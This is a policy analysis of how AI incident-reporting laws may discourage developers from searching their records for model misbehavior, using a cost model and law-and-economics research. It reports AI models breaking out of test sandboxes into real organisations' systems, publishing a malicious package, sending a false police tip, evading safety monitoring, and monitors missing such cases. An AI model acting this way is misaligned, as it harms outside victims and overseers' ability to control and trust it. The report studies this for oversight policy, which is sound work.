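# Developer incentives to avoid investigating model misbehavior under reporting duties

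## What AI reporting laws require and what starts the duty

Laws on reporting AI misbehavior require the developer of an advanced AI model to tell a public authority when the model has acted against the developer's intentions, for example by deceiving the developer, evading its monitoring, or taking actions nobody asked for. California adopted such a law in 2025, New York and Illinois have followed, and several versions are pending in Congress. Under the California law, the reporting deadline runs from the day the developer discovers the event. Because a developer doesn't have to report what it hasn't discovered, the law may give companies a reason not to search their records, not to write down what they find, or to describe a finding in terms that keep it outside the duty.

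A search in July 2026 by Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, illustrates the problem. On July 21 its competitor OpenAI disclosed that models under test had escaped their isolated environment and entered the systems of Hugging Face, a platform that hosts open-source AI models. Two days later Anthropic began to review the transcripts of its own cybersecurity tests, which record what a model read, wrote and did during each run. The review covered 141,006 runs and within a day had found three incidents in which a Claude model, whose instructions described a simulation with no internet access, had broken into a real organization's systems. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that one model obtained credentials and reached a database with several hundred rows of production data, and another published a malicious software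 package that ran on 15 real computers. The earliest incidents dated to April. The two victims that Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed the intrusions.

If the reviewers had also found a run in which Claude switched off a monitor and then lied to Anthropic about it, and that run met the conditions of the California law, Anthropic would have had 15 days to report it. Anthropic would have had no deadline if no one had read the transcripts.

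### How developers find misbehavior

Developers discover much misbehavior through evaluations, tests in which they give a model a task in a controlled environment and record what it does. Some evaluations measure skill. In the capture-the-flag exercises behind the July incidents, the model has to break into a machine and retrieve a hidden piece of information, and any misbehavior is a by-product. Other evaluations are designed to provoke misbehavior. In one experiment, Anthropic deliberately trained a model on 80 flawed environments in which cheating was rewarded, then put it through simulated scenarios where a second language model made up the result of every action. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the model broke out of its simulated sandbox, attacked simulated outside systems and repeatedly tried to get around safety monitoring to cheat on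 a task. Anthropic's public models did not misbehave to the same degree in the same cybersecurity simulations. The difference between the two kinds of evaluation matters legally because California's reporting duty excludes behavior that an evaluation is designed to elicit.

Searching transcripts after the fact uncovered the July intrusions. Developers store far more transcripts than their staff can read, so they use an automated monitor, either a language model or a set of rules, to flag transcripts for people to review. Until July, Anthropic generally ran such reviews on only a sample of its evaluation transcripts, though it watched some high-risk evaluations in real time. It later searched 481 million transcripts and found four cases of models reaching the open internet, as The Next Web reported in *Anthropic scanned 481 million transcripts to find four models*. Human reviewers can also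 make mistakes. Anthropic found that reviewers of its training environments had sometimes dismissed a monitor's flags as false positives, which kept flawed environments in use for too long.

Developers also monitor their models' work. Since the July incidents, Anthropic has run a classifier that looks for attempts to probe or escape a test environment. When it flags one, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic monitors its own employees' use of AI agents partly offline, by reviewing the work after it has finished. In August it extended these reviews to most internal use of its most capable agents.

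A developer can still discover an incident long after it happens. On July 18, 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5, working through example tasks on randomly chosen web pages, sent Philadelphia police a false tip about an unsolved homicide. The police system flagged the tip as spam. Anthropic discovered the submission 72 days later, on September 28, according to the police account in Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests*. The department called the delay unacceptable. In discussing the case, Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, distinguishes the timing of the event, its detection and the notice to those affected. California's deadline runs from detection.

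### California's SB 53

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, on September 29, 2025. It binds every frontier developer, meaning anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations. A frontier developer whose annual revenue, with that of its affiliates, exceeds $500 million counts as "large" and owes more. Every frontier developer, large or not, must report a "critical safety incident". The summary in Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53* (2025), a law firm's client note, gives four kinds:

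1. Someone gains unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model), alters them or takes them away, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm.
3. The developer loses control of a model, and death or bodily injury results.
4. A model deceives its developer in order to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring.

An event in the deception category must also meet four conditions. The model must deceive the developer, so a chatbot that lies to a customer does not count. The deception must serve to subvert controls or monitoring, which on a plain reading excludes a model that merely overstates the quality of its work. It must also happen outside an evaluation designed to elicit such behavior, and in a manner that demonstrates "materially increased catastrophic risk".

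The statute sets a high bar for catastrophic risk, which it defines as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; carrying out, with no meaningful human oversight, a cyberattack or an act that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it; or evading the control of its developer or user. The deception category doesn't require that anyone be harmed. But someone has to judge that a particular lie in a particular run makes harm on that scale materially more likely, and the developer is the first in a position to judge.

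The statute's reporting section, reproduced by the legal database Counsel Stack, gives a developer 15 days from "discovering" a critical safety incident to report it to the state's Office of Emergency Services. If the developer discovers that the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, it must report within 24 hours to an authority appropriate to the incident, which may be the police. The report to the Office need only give the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a plain description, and whether the incident involved the developer's internal use of the model. The developer may amend the report if it learns more.

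The analysis of the bill from the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, *SB 53* (2025), gives two different reporting deadlines. In its opening synopsis, reports are due within 15 days of the incident, but later in the analysis they are due within 15 days of discovering it. The deadlines are the same if the developer notices the incident at once. If the incident sits in an unread transcript for a year, the developer would be in breach of the first rule on the sixteenth day, while the 15 days under the second would not have started.

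California's Attorney General enforces the duty. Late amendments cut the maximum civil penalty from $10 million to $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large frontier developers, according to the text quoted in *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). A smaller company that trains a model above the computing threshold must also report, but this clause sets no fine if it fails to.

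Reports are largely confidential, and the statute exempts them from California's Public Records Act. Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)* page describes an online portal that accepts confidential reports from developers and members of the public. The Attorney General and Cal OES may share reports with the Legislature, the Governor, the federal government or other state agencies, but must strongly consider trade secrets and security when doing so. From January 2027, Cal OES must also send the Legislature and the Governor a yearly report with anonymized, aggregated figures. Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for a developer by sparing it at least some of the publicity that followed Anthropic's disclosures. It also makes it hard for outsiders to tell whether a developer has had no incidents or has not looked for any, since it would file no reports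 in either case.

### New York, Illinois and the European Union

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days under California's SB 53, and requires more detail in their published safety frameworks. Kodama and Chen judge the two laws otherwise quite similar. Illinois's frontier AI law, SB 315, also requires developers to report critical safety incidents.

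Developers that have signed the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which explains how to comply with the EU's AI Act, must track serious incidents and report them to the European AI Office. The deadline depends on the type of harm: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 days for a death, and 15 days for serious harm to health, fundamental rights, property or the environment.

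### Discovery, behavior and harm triggers

A trigger is the fact that starts a legal duty to report, and these laws use more than one kind. A harm trigger is an injury, death, damage or intrusion that a person or organization suffers. Most of the European list and three of California's four categories are harm triggers. A behavior trigger is something the model did, whether or not it hurt anyone. A discovery trigger exists only once the developer knows something, such as a finding in its own test records.

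A single rule can combine a harm or behavior trigger with a discovery trigger, because the first describes the event and the second sets when the duty begins. California's deception category combines behavior and discovery. The model's conduct defines the category, with no injury required, and the 15 days run from the developer's discovery.

California applies the word "discovering" to all four of its categories, but the word matters much more for deception. A death or injury leaves a victim, relatives, a hospital record and perhaps a police file, so the developer will probably hear of it even without investigating. When a model deceives its developer, the evidence is usually in transcripts that the company owns, and the duty can begin only if the deception fails or someone later finds it in the records.

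The deception category is the only one of the four that requires no harm, partly because of bargaining over the bill. According to the Assembly committee, amendments made to meet opponents' concerns confined certain categories of incident to those that "actually result in harm". A model's deceptive behavior can still trigger the duty without harm, but only if catastrophic risk is materially increased.

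### Federal law in December 2026

No federal law requires developers in general to report misbehavior as such. CNA described the general rules that apply instead in an explainer of September 16, 2026. A public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it determines that the incident is material to investors. This duty depends on the company both discovering the incident and judging it material, and it may soon apply to Anthropic, which filed for an initial public offering in October. All 50 states require companies to notify people when a breach exposes certain personal information. The Federal Trade Commission can pursue a company that misrepresents the safety of its systems. A developer that sees alarming behavior in testing may have no clear obligation to tell the public if there is no breach, no effect on investors and no injured consumer.

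The most developed proposal to change this is the FRONTIER Act, H.R. 9925, which Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, introduced on July 23 with five cosponsors, including Democrat Lori Trahan. Its sponsors want uniform national standards for transparency, independent audits and incident reporting, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). As introduced, the bill would give developers 72 hours to report a critical safety incident. Three of its four kinds of incident do not require harm: unauthorized access to model weights, deception of the developer to subvert its controls, and loss of control of a model. The loss-of-control category is therefore triggered by a model's behavior, whereas California's requires a death or injury. The bill would also bar states from imposing new incident-reporting obligations.

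The AI Kill Switch Act, H.R. 9917, dates from the same day. The bill, from Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, would require companies to report covered incidents to the Department of Homeland Security within 15 days and would let the department order a slowdown or shutdown. Penalties would reach $2 million a day, or $20 million a day for defying an emergency order. The bill defines covered incidents narrowly. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) quotes the requirement that they occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing" (red-teaming is deliberately trying to make a system fail). The intrusions that Anthropic found in July all happened in structured testing.

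Neither bill had become law by the start of December. As of mid-September, none of the AI bills that had cleared committee over the summer had reached the House floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). On November 26 the Kill Switch Act was still in the Homeland Security Committee. By then Trahan had published an outline of a revised FRONTIER Act, but no bill text. Her revision would override weaker state laws but leave stricter ones in place. Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, cite a Politico report that her version would expand incident reporting and that Obernolte had not signed on to the changes. Bills that do not pass before January 3, 2027 will lapse with the current Congress. Democrats won both chambers in November and will set the next Congress's agenda.

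The White House has moved faster, but with less legal force. On October 4, President Trump created the Super Intelligence Force, a task force under the director of national intelligence, Jay Clayton. On October 9, Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which described less serious misbehavior, some of it on government websites. One model under test had submitted 20 incomplete visa applications through the State Department's public site. The task force responded the same day that AI companies must disclose and remedy such incidents, and that this was a national security obligation, not a voluntary step. Its statement named no enforcement mechanism or penalty, as Aydogan (2026) noted in *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*. Eight days later, Clayton was still describing mandatory reporting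 as under consideration, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’* (2026). The task force has 120 days from its creation, until early February 2027, to send the president its recommendations.

In mid-October the task force put Emil Michael, an under secretary of war, in charge of designing a process for companies to notify federal officials. A day later the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published guidance on handling incidents in the training and testing of AI agents. According to Hoefer, the guidance defines a "control incident" as a significant action that an agent takes without being told to and that undermines the safeguards its operator uses to limit the task or maintain human oversight. An event counts whether or not it affects anyone outside the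 company, and near-misses are defined separately. This behavior trigger is wider than California's because it requires neither deception nor catastrophic risk. Companies that choose to follow the voluntary guidance would preserve evidence, keep tamper-resistant logs and share incidents and near-misses with the three agencies.

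## When a reporting duty makes investigation unprofitable

A developer decides how many of its stored transcripts to search. Finding misbehavior lets the developer fix the problem before it becomes expensive. Under a reporting duty, the developer must also either report what it finds, and risk lawsuits, delay and bad publicity, or break the law by staying silent. A short calculation shows when this added cost is large enough to stop a search that the developer would otherwise have made.

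### The decision to search

The calculation uses six quantities:

- p is the chance that the AI model has misbehaved.
- d is the chance that a search finds the misbehavior, if there is any.
- c is the cost of the search, mostly computing and staff time.
- B is the loss that the developer avoids by finding the misbehavior and fixing it. It covers only the developer's own loss and leaves out harm to other people for which the developer would never pay.
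- R is the cost of reporting: everything the developer expects to lose by telling the authority.
- H is the expected cost of hiding a finding, which is the chance of exposure multiplied by the loss if exposed.

Suppose for now that the developer must report every finding, cares only about expected money, and faces no penalty for failing to search. If it finds misbehavior, it fixes the problem and avoids the loss B. It then either reports, at a cost of R, or hides the finding, at an expected cost of H. It picks the cheaper option, so it pays min(R, H), the smaller of the two numbers. A finding is therefore worth B − min(R, H). A search produces a finding with probability p × d, so the developer searches only if

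p × d × (B − min(R, H)) > c

Without a reporting duty, the developer has nothing to hide, and investigation is profitable when p × d × B > c. A reporting duty can only reduce the left-hand side.

### A worked example

The figures in this example are invented. A developer thinks there is a 10% chance that its model has misbehaved in a recent batch of runs. A search would cost $1 million and would find the misbehavior 80% of the time. If the developer leaves the misbehavior unfixed, there is a 10% chance that it will cost the company $200 million, so B is $20 million. Reporting would cost $10 million.

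A search has a 0.1 × 0.8 = 8% chance of finding something. With no duty to report, the search is worth 0.08 × $20 million = $1.6 million, which is more than its $1 million cost, so the developer searches.

Suppose the law requires a report but the authority is unlikely to catch a developer that stays silent. If the chance of exposure is 2% and exposure would cost $100 million, H, the expected cost of hiding, is $2 million. Hiding is cheaper than reporting, and the search is worth 0.08 × $18 million = $1.44 million. The developer therefore searches and fixes any problem it finds, but doesn't report it.

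Suppose instead that better enforcement raises the chance of exposure to 20%, which makes H $20 million. The developer would now report anything it found, because reporting costs half as much as hiding. But the search is worth only 0.08 × $10 million = $0.8 million, which is less than it costs, so the developer stops searching. The table adds two cases in which it starts again.

| Case | B | R | H | Value of the search | What the developer does |
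|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No duty | $20m | none | none | $1.6m | Searches |
| Weakly enforced duty | $20m | $10m | $2m | $1.44m | Searches and hides |
| Well-enforced duty | $20m | $10m | $20m | $0.8m | Does not search |
| Well-enforced duty, cheaper reporting | $20m | $5m | $20m | $1.2m | Searches and reports |
| Well-enforced duty, larger avoided loss | $30m | $10m | $20m | $1.6m | Searches and reports |

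With R at $10 million and B at $20 million, no level of enforcement leads the developer to report. The search pays only if the cheaper of reporting and hiding costs less than $7.5 million, so the developer searches and hides when H is below $7.5 million and doesn't search when H is above it. If R is $5 million, raising H past $5 million makes the developer report instead of hide.

In this example, stronger enforcement alone leaves the public worse off. The authority receives no report under either weak or strong enforcement, but under weak enforcement the developer still finds and fixes the misbehavior.

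California's maximum fine of $1 million adds at most that amount to H for a single unreported incident, even if exposure is certain. That is low enough to put a developer in the hiding case unless it also fears other consequences, such as lawsuits, lost customers or angry regulators. The $10 million maximum that lawmakers dropped would not have produced a report in this example either. With certain exposure, it would have made H equal to R, and the developer would have stopped searching.

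Assuming that every finding is reportable overstates the disincentive under a narrow law. If only one finding in ten meets California's catastrophic-risk condition, the well-enforced duty lowers the value of the average finding by $1 million instead of $10 million, and the search is worth $1.52 million. The developer keeps searching, and the authority gets few reports. A broader behavior trigger, such as the "control incident" in the voluntary federal guidance, would bring in more reports if Congress made it mandatory, but R would also apply to more findings. The developer could also avoid R and part of H by describing a finding as something minor.

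The developer also has to estimate p before it searches, and news can change that estimate. OpenAI's disclosure in July gave other developers reason to suspect their own models, and Anthropic's review followed. If the developer's estimate doubles to 20% in the well-enforced case, the search is worth $1.6 million, so it searches and reports.

### Four ways to change the calculation

Each of the four remedies examined later acts on a different part of the calculation.

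A safe harbor lowers R by reducing penalties for a developer that finds, reports and fixes a problem. In the example, cutting R to $5 million led the developer to search again.

A harm trigger that outsiders can see raises B. If the developer will have to report an injury or intrusion whether or not it has searched, finding the cause early lets it avoid that report as well as the other losses. The developer also no longer has to report misbehavior that it fixes before anyone is hurt, although the authority then learns nothing about it.

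Whistleblower protection raises H because more people inside the company can safely expose a hidden finding. On its own, it can push a developer from hiding findings to not looking for them, as stronger enforcement did in the example. It works better alongside a measure that lowers R.

A duty to search takes away the developer's freedom to stay ignorant. In the well-enforced case, searching loses the developer $0.2 million on average, so an expected penalty above $0.2 million for not searching would be enough to make it search and then report.

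### Reporting what one already knows

The choice between R and H comes from the economics of law enforcement. In *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, Kaplow and Shavell (1994) modeled people who gain different amounts from a harmful act and decide whether to commit it. An authority examines some fraction of the population, at a cost per examination, and fines anyone it finds to have committed the act. They then added the option to confess, in which case a person pays a smaller fine for certain and avoids examination.

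If the fine is $1,000 and the authority examines one person in ten, an offender who stays silent expects to pay $100, so confessing is at least as good if it costs $100 or less. If the authority sets the fine for confessing at exactly $100, committing the act costs the same as before, so deterrence doesn't change. But the authority no longer has to examine those who confess, and offenders who dislike risk no longer bear any. Kaplow and Shavell proved that, in this setting, the best scheme with self-reporting always beats the best scheme without it. The advantage can disappear if reports are expensive to process, because the authority has to collect a payment from every offender, not just from those it would have caught.

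They also considered acts of different severity, where an offender might confess to a lesser one. In the best scheme, the authority examines people who report nothing at the highest rate, examines some of those who admit to minor acts, and examines none of those who confess to the most serious acts. Applied to AI developers, this suggests that an authority with limited staff should give the most scrutiny to developers that file no reports.

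Kaplow and Shavell's condition for reporting is that R be no greater than H. The well-enforced case above meets it, since reporting costs $10 million and hiding costs $20 million, but the developer makes no report because it hasn't investigated and so has found nothing to report. The 1994 analysis assumes that offenders know what they did. Kaplow and Shavell acknowledged that this is not always so, and gave the example of a firm that doesn't know one of its chemicals is a regulated toxic substance. A developer whose model may have deceived it usually doesn't know at first whether it has.

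In their analysis, the authority also sets the entire cost of confessing. A real authority can reduce its own fines, but much of R may come from lawsuits and publicity that it doesn't control. When H is only $2 million, the developer would report only if the whole of R fell to $2 million.

### Paying to find one's own violations

*Controlling Corporate Misconduct* (Arlen and Kraakman, 1997) examines how the law should treat companies whose employees commit crimes. In the United States, a company is traditionally liable for crimes that employees commit in the course of their work, no matter what precautions it took and even if it told them not to. This rule, called strict liability, could give the company a reason to watch its employees closely.

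Arlen and Kraakman showed that holding a company liable for its employees' crimes can discourage it from monitoring them, because monitoring affects the company's expected penalties in two ways. Employees who expect to be caught commit fewer crimes, which lowers the penalties. But the government is more likely to learn of the crimes that still happen, which raises them. The second effect, which they call liability enhancement, can outweigh the first.

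In one example, five employees commit a crime if the company does not monitor, and the government detects each crime with probability 1/5, so the company expects to pay 5 × 1/5 = 1 fine. If it monitors, only three employees commit a crime, but the probability of detection rises to 1/2, so it expects to pay 3 × 1/2 = 1.5 fines plus the cost of monitoring. The company therefore will not monitor. Raising the fine doesn't help, because it increases the expected fines in both cases by the same proportion. The argument and its mathematical proof come from Arlen (1994), *The Potentially Perverse Effects of Corporate Criminal Liability*.

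Arlen and Kraakman found that even where strict liability leads a company to monitor, it gives the company too little incentive to do so. In a second version of the example, monitoring cuts the crimes from five to two and raises the chance of detection to 1/3. If the fine is three times the harm of a crime, to make up for the two in three that go undetected, the company's expected fines fall by only the harm of one crime, although society avoids three. The fine would have to be nine times the harm for the company to gain as much from monitoring as society does, and a fine that large would lead the company to spend too much on other precautions and produce too little.

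Monitoring can increase a company's penalties because the government can obtain what the company learns. Arlen and Kraakman pointed out that prosecutors can subpoena company records, and that a company cannot use the right against self-incrimination to withhold them. In the Princeton Newport case, the government used the trading firm's own trading records and its recordings of traders' phone calls. The government could similarly use transcripts that an AI developer has reviewed.

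Their solution is to make the penalty depend on whether the company monitored. Suppose a company escapes liability if it monitors properly, and the fine is twice the cost of monitoring. In the first example, a company that doesn't monitor expects to pay one fine, which is twice the cost of monitoring. A company that monitors pays only for the monitoring, so monitoring is cheaper. Arlen and Kraakman's preferred rule keeps some liability even for companies that meet all their duties, so that they still bear the cost of the harm their business causes. It also adds a large penalty for companies that fail to monitor, investigate or report.

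This solution requires a court to know how much monitoring is enough. If the court sets the standard too low, companies monitor too little, and if it sets the standard too high or leaves it vague, they may waste money. Arlen and Kraakman thought that even a poorly specified duty would usually do better than strict liability, which may produce no monitoring at all. Courts would find it easier to check whether a company installed recording equipment than whether its staff listened to the recordings with care. With AI developers, courts would similarly find it hard to judge how well staff review what an automated monitor flags.

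*Environmental Self-Auditing* (Pfaff and Sanchirico, 2000) comes closer to the developer's situation. It analyzes a firm that does not know how much pollution it is causing and must pay for an investigation to find out, after which it can decide whether to fix the problem. Investigating also makes the regulator more likely to discover the violation, because it leaves documents and gives employees something to disclose. For example, a costly internal review at the brewer Coors found that spilled beer was producing illegal ethanol emissions. Colorado then sought more than $1 million in fines, although according to Pfaff and Sanchirico the state would never have known about the emissions otherwise.

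Ordinary fines fail here because investigating a leak makes the regulator more likely to detect it. Suppose a leak does $300,000 of harm, and the regulator has a 30% chance of detecting it if the firm has investigated and a 15% chance if it hasn't. The regulator wants a firm that knows about the leak to take the full harm into account, so it sets the fine at $1 million, which makes that firm's expected fine $300,000. A firm that hasn't investigated expects to pay only $150,000.

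If the leak would cost $200,000 to repair, a firm that knew about it would repair it, and society would be $100,000 better off. But the firm is $50,000 better off not knowing, even before counting the cost of investigating. If the repair would cost $400,000, it isn't worth making, so investigating changes nothing for anyone else but raises the firm's expected fine by $150,000. Pfaff and Sanchirico identified both of these gaps between the firm's gain and society's, and each leads to too little investigation. A negligence rule, which fines the firm only for harm that was worth fixing, removes the second gap but not the first.

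Their benchmark solution is a higher fine for firms that did not investigate. In the figures above, a $2 million fine for a firm that did not investigate and a $1 million fine for one that did both come to an expected $300,000, so a firm no longer saves anything by staying ignorant.

A regulator usually can't see how hard a firm investigated, so Pfaff and Sanchirico proposed three substitutes. The first is how the regulator found the violation. In their example, the regulator detects 30% of violations at firms that investigated, and in 70% of those cases it finds a revealing internal document. It detects 15% at firms that did not investigate, and finds such a document in only 20% of those cases. The expected fine then equals the harm for both kinds of firm if the fine is four-thirds of the harm for violations found through documents and eight times the harm for the rest. (The article prints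 the lower fine as one-third of the harm, but the expected fines equal the harm only at four-thirds.) Under this rule, a developer whose own search records led the authority to an incident would pay less than one with no records.

The second substitute is disclosure. The regulator lowers the fine for firms that report, which rewards investigation because only a firm that investigated has anything to report. Pfaff and Sanchirico warned that firms might report their milder violations to draw attention away from worse ones. A firm that hadn't investigated might invent a moderate violation for the same purpose.

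The third is an extra fine for any harm that the firm would have fixed had it known. Pfaff and Sanchirico call this inverse negligence, and it punishes the firm for its ignorance. Criminal law usually does the opposite and punishes a firm more harshly if it knew about a harm and left it alone. To apply the extra fine, the regulator has to estimate what a repair would have cost, which may be hard when the violation is a flaw in an AI model that even the developer isn't sure how to fix.

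### When good news is worth having

In the calculation, the developer does not gain from a search that finds nothing. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *Mandatory Versus Voluntary Disclosure of Product Risks*, considered firms that do gain from good news. Each firm sells a different product, does not know how dangerous it is, and can pay to find out. Consumers buy less of a product they think is dangerous. The firms are not liable for the harm their products cause. Polinsky and Shavell compared a rule that makes firms disclose whatever they learn with one that lets them choose whether to disclose it.

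If disclosure is voluntary, a firm publishes good results and keeps quiet about bad ones. Consumers know this, so they are wary of silent firms, but a firm with bad news can hide among those that never investigated. If disclosure is mandatory, a firm that learns bad news must publish it. Consumers then take silence to mean that the firm doesn't know, and treat its product as having average risk.

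Mandatory disclosure therefore makes information less valuable to the firm, because the firm can no longer hide a bad result and loses fewer sales by staying ignorant. As a result, fewer firms investigate. But Polinsky and Shavell proved that information keeps some value even under mandatory disclosure. The firm can adjust its price to what it learns, and it gains more from good news than it loses from bad news, so firms that can investigate cheaply still do.

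Either rule can be better for society. Mandatory disclosure gives consumers better information about the risks that firms have investigated, and voluntary disclosure leads firms to investigate more. Polinsky and Shavell could not find a simple condition that determines which effect is larger. They noted that if the government could perfectly regulate how much firms investigate, it should also require them to disclose. Regulators know too little to do this well. For example, American rules require bicycle makers to test their brakes for a 150-pound rider but not for a heavier one.

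A reward for a clean result would also change the developer's decision. In the well-enforced case, the search is worth $0.8 million and finds nothing 92% of the time. If a clean result brought in $250,000 of extra business, the search would be worth $1.03 million, and the developer would search. Customers would have to believe the result, though. Polinsky and Shavell assumed that firms can prove what they found, perhaps by having a reputable independent body vouch for their tests. AI developers would need something similar, because outsiders can't read their transcripts.

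The effect of strict liability on investigation depends on whether investigating makes a firm more likely to be caught. Arlen and Kraakman found that strict liability can stop a company from investigating at all, because in their analysis investigation helps the government catch the company. Polinsky and Shavell found that if firms must pay for all the harm their products cause, mandatory and voluntary disclosure have the same effect, and firms still have a reason to learn about risk. In their analysis, the firm pays for every injury whether or not it investigated, so learning about a risk doesn't increase its chance of paying. Pfaff and Sanchirico made the same comparison with earlier work by Shavell, in which investigation did not affect detection and ordinary strict liability worked. A reporting duty is therefore most likely to discourage investigation when the only evidence is in the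 developer's own records, and least likely to when outsiders would probably detect the harm.

### What the calculation leaves out

Developers read transcripts for reasons other than finding reportable misbehavior. The same review can reveal a broken test, a security hole or a training environment that rewards cheating, and fixing these improves the product. If those benefits were worth just over $0.2 million, the developer in the well-enforced case would go ahead with the search. Most real searches probably have some such benefit. The duty is more likely to discourage searches meant mainly to find out whether a model has deceived its developer, which are also the most likely to uncover a reportable deception.

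The calculation also treats searching as a yes-or-no choice, but a developer can search a smaller sample, set its monitor to flag only extreme cases, or ask its lawyers to run the review. It can also search now and decide later how much to write down. Each of these options changes d, R or H a little, so a reporting duty may make searches worse without ending them.

The people who decide whether to investigate may have different interests from the company's. Arlen and Kraakman assumed that a firm maximizes its profits, but noted that managers of large public companies bear much of the burden of policing and little of the liability, so they may search less than the company's own interest requires. Conversely, a researcher who took the job because she worries about dangerous AI may search transcripts even when doing so is unprofitable for the company, and may refuse to hide what she finds. The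 developer may keep searching at a loss if such people control the search budget. Even without that control, they can raise H, since a manager who wants to hide a finding has to persuade them to keep quiet.

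## Not looking

A developer that would rather not find reportable misbehavior seldom has to cancel a search, because it can read fewer transcripts, run easier tests, leave its employees' use of AI unmonitored, or limit an inquiry to certain months and kinds of record. Each of these choices also saves money or time, so an outsider who learns that a company read only a few of its transcripts can't tell whether it was avoiding a reporting duty or keeping costs down.

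### How a search shrinks

Serious misbehavior is rare, so when a developer reviews only a sample of its transcripts, as Anthropic generally did before July 2026, the size of the sample largely determines what it finds. The three intrusions that Anthropic reported in July came from six runs out of 141,006. A random 1% sample of those runs would have had about a 6% chance of including any of the six, and a 10% sample would have had about a 47% chance. A developer chooses the sample size when it sets the budget for review, usually before anyone suspects a problem.

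Sometimes nobody has the job of reading the records. Anthropic acknowledged that it and Irregular, the outside company that built the tests, could have reviewed transcripts or network logs more thoroughly. Casar (2026), a member of Congress, wrote to Anthropic's chief executive in September to ask whether anyone had collected the network logs of the test environments and who, if anyone, was responsible for reviewing them. He also asked again whether anyone at either company had noticed unusual activity before July 23, a question he had asked in August and Anthropic had not answered.

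Which tests a developer runs matters as much as whether it reads the results. In September, Anthropic acknowledged that its pre-release testing had given no warning of misbehavior this severe. It had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of a simulation with signs of the real internet and had no solution within the permitted scope. When it built one after the incidents, Claude Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action roughly 80% of the time, and two newer models did so roughly 30% of the time. If Anthropic had never built the exercise, nobody outside the company would have noticed the gap in its testing.

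Under California's law, a developer that deliberately tests for deception doesn't have to report what it elicits, which removes one reason for leaving such tests out. The exemption doesn't cover deception that nobody tried to elicit, which a developer might find by reading transcripts of ordinary tests and internal work.

A developer can screen every transcript and still miss misbehavior. Anthropic checked whether its new offline monitors, which look for sabotage and recklessness in a model's written reasoning, would have caught the three July incidents. They would have missed the one in which Mythos 5 published a malicious software package, because the monitor treated the environment as simulated based on the model's reasoning. Separate monitors that block actions as they happen caught the same behavior reliably. A company that used only the offline monitors could truthfully claim to have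 checked all its records.

Developers can most easily avoid looking for misbehavior when they use a model internally. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Delaney, Maheshwari et al., 2026) notes that companies use their most advanced models internally for weeks or months before any public release. Claude Mythos Preview was available inside Anthropic for at least six weeks before the company announced it, and OpenAI used GPT-4 internally for roughly six months before its launch. An internal model may have access to training systems, security controls and the company's code, but no customer or outside researcher can observe it. If the developer doesn't monitor the model, probably nobody will discover what it does.

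Finally, a developer can choose where an inquiry stops. Anthropic's July review covered cybersecurity runs in which the company believed Claude could have reached the internet. To publish quickly, Anthropic relied on an AI agent to find those runs, and the agent missed a set that had internet access. The company found the missing transcripts in August, while gathering material for METR, an independent evaluation organization that had agreed to investigate. They contained a fourth intrusion, by an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, which took place in January, before the earliest of the first three in April.

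In its later search of 481 million transcripts, Anthropic first scanned for signs of internet access, such as web addresses, and then had Claude review the 9.2 million transcripts the scan flagged. The company found no further incidents as serious. It then extended the search to less serious cases and to tests in which it had deliberately given Claude internet access, according to an October post by Anthropic quoted in PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026). Anthropic found the visa applications and the false police tip at that stage.

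These searches looked for models that had reached the outside world. The first scan could have missed a model that deceived its developer without touching the internet. Casar had asked more broadly how many times in the past year a model in internal use had acted outside its authorized container. According to his September letter, Anthropic's reply did not address that question.

### The duty to summarize "any assessment"

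California's law contains a second reporting duty, which covers internal use and applies whether or not anything has gone wrong. California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires large frontier developers to send Cal OES "a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk resulting from internal use" of their models every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that they choose and communicate in writing.

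Arnold and Llerena (2026), of the Institute for Law and AI, write in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* that a company that has to report only when it assesses a risk has a reason to skip the assessment, or to do it less rigorously, unless the law sets minimum requirements. They were writing about transparency laws in general, but their description fits the word "any" in the California statute. Read literally, it leaves a developer that makes no assessment with nothing to summarize.

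The incentive not to look is probably weaker for assessments than for incidents. A developer must send summaries of its assessments whether they are reassuring or worrying, so filing one is not an admission that something went wrong. The statute also exempts the summaries from public-records requests and limits access within Cal OES to staff with a specific need to know. But sending an assessment that finds serious danger still hurts the developer, and a developer that expects such a result gains the most by not assessing.

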